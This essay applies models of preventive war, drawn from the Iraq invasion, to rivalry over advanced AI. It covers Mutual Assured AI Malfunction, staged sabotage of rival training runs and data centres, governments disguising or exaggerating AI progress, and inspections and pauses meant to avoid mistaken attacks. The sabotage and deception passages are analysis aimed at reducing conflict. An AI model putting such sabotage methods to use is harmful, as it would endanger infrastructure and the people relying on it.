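If the stronger state could see everything, its threat to attack any weapons programme would be believable, so the weaker state would not start one and there would be no war. When it cannot see clearly, the weaker state will build weapons if it never attacks, but attacking at every suspicion would mean many needless wars. It therefore attacks only sometimes, and sometimes the country it attacks has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro call such a war "mistaken" and think the Iraq war was one.

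The stronger state's choice reduces to a simple rule:

Attack if p × L > W

Here p is the chance that the programme exists, L is the loss if the other state gets the weapon, and W is the loss from a war that would prevent this. The state attacks whenever p is above W/L. The losses in the next table are invented.

| Case | Loss (L) | Cost of war (W) | Attack if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
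| Iraq, as officials saw it before September 2001 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Iraq, as they saw it afterwards | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| North Korea | 1,000 | 2,000 | Never |
| Iraq after September 2001, with a realistic cost of war | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

After the attacks of September 2001, officials thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would do much more harm than they had previously believed, although they had learned nothing new about Iraq's weapons from the attacks. They therefore became willing to act on a lower probability that Iraq had such weapons. The "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government should treat a very unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. If a government weighs the expected harm of waiting against the harm of war, a 1% threshold makes sense only if the catastrophe would be a hundred times worse than the war. North Korea had a nuclear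 programme, but Washington did not attack because North Korea could have done terrible damage to South Korea with ordinary artillery.

### The option of waiting

The rule compares attacking now with never attacking. In March 2003 Washington could also have let the inspectors continue, and on reasonable assumptions that was the better choice.

Take the first row of the table and suppose officials think there is a 20% chance of a programme. Attacking costs 100 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 200, so the rule favours war. Now suppose that a few more months of inspections cost 10 and have an 80% chance of finding a programme if it exists. The government attacks if they find one. If they find nothing, the chance of a programme falls to about 5%, which is below the threshold, and the government stays out. The expected cost of this plan is

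10 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 66

Waiting is the best choice unless there is more than about a 24% chance that an existing programme would finish before inspectors found it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq would probably need until 2007 to 2009 to build a nuclear weapon, unless it obtained the uranium or plutonium abroad. Waiting a few months would therefore have added little risk. Spaniel also argues on Duck of Minerva that inspectors slow a programme down even when they cannot find it, because the state can no longer use the cheapest and most obvious sites.

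Spaniel also thinks that Washington ignored a real change in Iraq's behaviour. With 100,000 American troops in Kuwait by mid-February, Saddam could see that the threat was serious, and Iraqi officials tried almost frantically to help Blix. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports were ambiguous until the end. They add that even proof in March that Iraq was disarmed might not have been enough to prevent the invasion, because Washington doubted that it would notice a programme started later. That doubt is a fair argument for long-term monitoring but a weaker one for invading that month.

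More inspections would not have mattered to an official who used the second row of the table. That official attacks if the chance of a programme is above 2%, and after the failed search it is still about 5%. Inspectors will rarely reduce the chance to below 2%, so a government that adopts such a threshold has in effect decided on war before they start.

### Lake's objection

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, doubts that either side was calculating this way. He thinks leaders in both capitals deluded themselves, and that explaining the war requires a theory of how people actually form beliefs.

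Lake points out in his reply to Debs and Monteiro that their model depends on uncertainty, whereas almost everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons. Officials also judged success by whether they could remove Saddam and ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Saddam told Piro that he had miscalculated President Bush's intentions and had expected only a limited attack.

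Debs and Monteiro answer that Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational, since he hoped that Russia or France would stop the war or that American casualties would turn voters against it. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, they accept that misperception may have played a part alongside the dynamics they describe.

Lake's objection applies to the numbers officials put into the formula, not to the formula itself. They set p too high and W too low, and both errors favoured war. Correcting only W, the cost of war, would have raised the threshold in the table from 2% to 20%. Officials who were already almost certain that Iraq had a programme would also have learned little from a search that found nothing.

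Historians disagree about how much Iraq's suspected weapons mattered to the US decision to invade. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides the scholarship into a security school and a hegemony school. The security school, which includes Jervis, holds that officials sincerely feared Iraqi weapons and terrorism after September 2001. The hegemony school holds that they mainly wanted to extend American power and used the weapons as a pretext. If the hegemony school is right, a better inspection report would not have prevented the war, although it might have reduced the government's support at home and abroad. Scholars have seen only a fraction of the official records, so the question is still open.

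### Sabotage as a way to enforce restraint

Similar decisions could arise over AI without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will let a rival try to dominate the world with a far more capable AI. If the rival succeeds, the others are at its mercy, and if it loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. The other powers will therefore sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

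A government could escalate its attacks on an AI project in stages. It would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected. It could then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by wider hostilities. Protecting a project would be hard, because burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it.

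MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would strike back. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out an important difference. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM calls for an attack before a rival's project is finished, when its progress may be hard to see. In this respect, MAIM is closer to the invasion of Iraq than to nuclear deterrence.

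*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three steps for the case in which the United States leads. Its author, Delaney, estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one person's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail at several points.

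Less destructive sabotage would also make mistaken attacks more common. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. Each attack would do less damage, but the rule p × L > W implies that governments would attack on weaker evidence. Suppose a government would lose 1,000 if a rival succeeded, and would lose 5 by launching a covert cyberattack that prevents half of the 1,000 loss. The attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of a dangerous project is above 1%. A government that sabotaged every project it thought 2% likely to be dangerous would be wrong 49 times in 50.

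The victims would eventually retaliate, so the real loss would be greater than 5. They might also retaliate for attacks that never happened. Large training runs often go wrong on their own, and a laboratory that expected sabotage could easily blame a rival for an ordinary fault.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of hitting the wrong target and want inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. But inspections that reveal where a data centre keeps its chips, cables and cooling equipment also reveal how to sabotage it. In Iraq, American planners used UNSCOM's information to choose bombing targets. A government that openly prepares to sabotage its rivals will find it harder to persuade them to open their data centres.

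### False alarms

AI companies do many things that a nervous rival could misread. They keep secrets from competitors, make big claims to investors and buy as many chips as they can. AI Frontiers gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service.

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory is close to a decisive advance. The laboratory's chief executive then tells investors that superintelligence is a year away. If 60% of laboratories close to such an advance would make that claim, and 50% of other laboratories would too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The laboratory then stops publishing its research and buys a large number of chips, each of which we assume is twice as likely if the advance is real. Analysts who treat the three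 signs as independent multiply the ratios to get 4.8, which raises their estimate from 5% to 20%.

But the signs may have a single ordinary cause. A company preparing to sell shares might talk up its prospects, stop publishing on its lawyers' advice and spend the new money on chips. If the three signs together have a ratio of only 2, the analysts' belief should rise to about 10%.

A government that was behind in AI could also hint that it had a powerful secret system, to discourage a rival from attacking or to impress its own public. People attribute the same strategy, deterrence by doubt, to Saddam. But another rival that feared strong AI systems might respond with sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of a project to fortify data centres could frighten other governments.

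AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government thinks its rival will attack if the rival believes a breakthrough is near, and so wants to attack first. This can happen even if neither is close to a breakthrough.

### Hidden leads

A laboratory that is really ahead has the opposite reason to mislead. Under MAIM, a project is in most danger when it looks close to success but has not yet succeeded, so its government would want it to look slow and disappointing until it was finished. AI Frontiers predicts that governments will spread such false information, perhaps with the help of AI.

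Counting chips may not reveal such a lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released its R1 model, which needed far less infrastructure than the leading American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Foreign governments can evidently misjudge even a company that is not hiding its results.

Suppose a government believes a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP. A rival laboratory has 10,000 H100s, which would take about 290 days to train it at the slower rate used earlier for hidden clusters. If the laboratory has secretly found a method that needs a tenth as much compute, it will finish in about 29 days. The government could count every chip correctly and still expect the model almost nine months after it was finished.

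Waiting is therefore riskier than it was in Iraq. In the earlier calculation, waiting was the best choice unless the chance that the programme would finish first was above about 24%. That chance was tiny for an Iraqi nuclear weapon in the spring of 2003, but it could be large for a training run that lasts a month.

### What to do before using force

Governments could make waiting safer by pausing the suspected activity. Resolution 1441 let inspectors in Iraq freeze a site, so that nobody could move anything in or out while they examined it. An AI agreement could let inspectors suspend work at a suspected data centre for a week, with the chips switched off and all records preserved. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch, which could serve the same purpose if each government could trigger a short pause.

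A pause would be fairly cheap. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour (an assumed price), pausing 20,000 chips for a week costs about $6.7 million. The government that asked for the pause could pay if inspectors found nothing, which would discourage frivolous requests. However, a pause cannot stop a cluster that nobody has found. Hospitals and other essential services using the data centre would also need to run their work elsewhere.

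The parties should also agree in advance what kind of evidence justifies each response. Refusing an inspection should have a definite penalty, such as losing some of the agreement's benefits after three days, but should not count as proof of a secret training run. For a response as serious as force, governments could require physical evidence, such as undeclared chips or records of a forbidden run, confirmed by at least two independent sources. Executives' boasts and a lack of published research might justify a visit but nothing more.

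Clear thresholds let a government increase its computing power gradually while staying just below them. Delaney notes that AI development offers no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable, and that a somewhat vague threat may still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still somewhat careful. The parties could therefore publish precise thresholds for inspections and penalties and say less about when they would use force. That would risk misunderstanding where it is most dangerous, but a published threshold for force could be worse if it obliged a government to attack despite its leaders' doubts.

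Dissenting analysts need a way to reach the people who decide. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau rightly disagreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Energy Department specialists rightly disputed the claim about the aluminium tubes. The classified estimate included their objections, but a Senate committee later found that the public version had dropped many of the phrases that marked judgements as uncertain. Before any use of force, a separate team could write the best innocent explanation of the same evidence, and leaders would have to read it alongside the accusation.

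Both teams should also write down beforehand which inspection results would change their minds, and revise their estimates once inspectors report. This would make it harder for honest analysts to explain away inspections that find nothing, though it would not stop a leader who wanted a war for other reasons.

Finally, governments should compare force with milder responses as well as with doing nothing. The next table uses invented figures for the losses from each response and assumes that a successful secret project would cause a loss of 1,000. The last column shows where each response becomes the best of the four.

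| Response | Cost | Share of the loss it prevents | Better than doing nothing above | Best choice above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | 5 | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Suspending the agreement's benefits | 45 | 50% | 9% | 20% |
| Covert sabotage | 145 | 70% | 21% | 50% |
| Missile strike | 325 | 90% | 36% | 90% |

A leader who considers only a missile strike or doing nothing would attack once the chance of a secret project reached 36%. One who considers all four options would wait until it reached 90%. In the example of the boastful laboratory, analysts who counted the three signs separately would be just suspicious enough to suspend benefits, while those who saw that the signs had a common cause would ask for an inspection.

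Starting with mild measures also gives the accused government time to explain itself or back down. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show Washington how seriously China took the matter and leave time to negotiate. However, the accused government may see the first step as the start of a war, and covert sabotage is a poor signal if the victim thinks its equipment has failed on its own. Open, reversible steps, such as suspending chip sales, are easier to understand.

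These rules would be hard to write during a crisis. The forum post *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* argues that the September 2001 attacks gave influence to a faction that already wanted to remove Saddam, even though Iraq had not carried them out. A serious AI accident could similarly strengthen officials who had long wanted to strike a rival's data centres. Even if the rival had nothing to do with the accident, every later suspicion would seem more dangerous, which would lower the threshold for force as the 2001 attacks did for Iraq.
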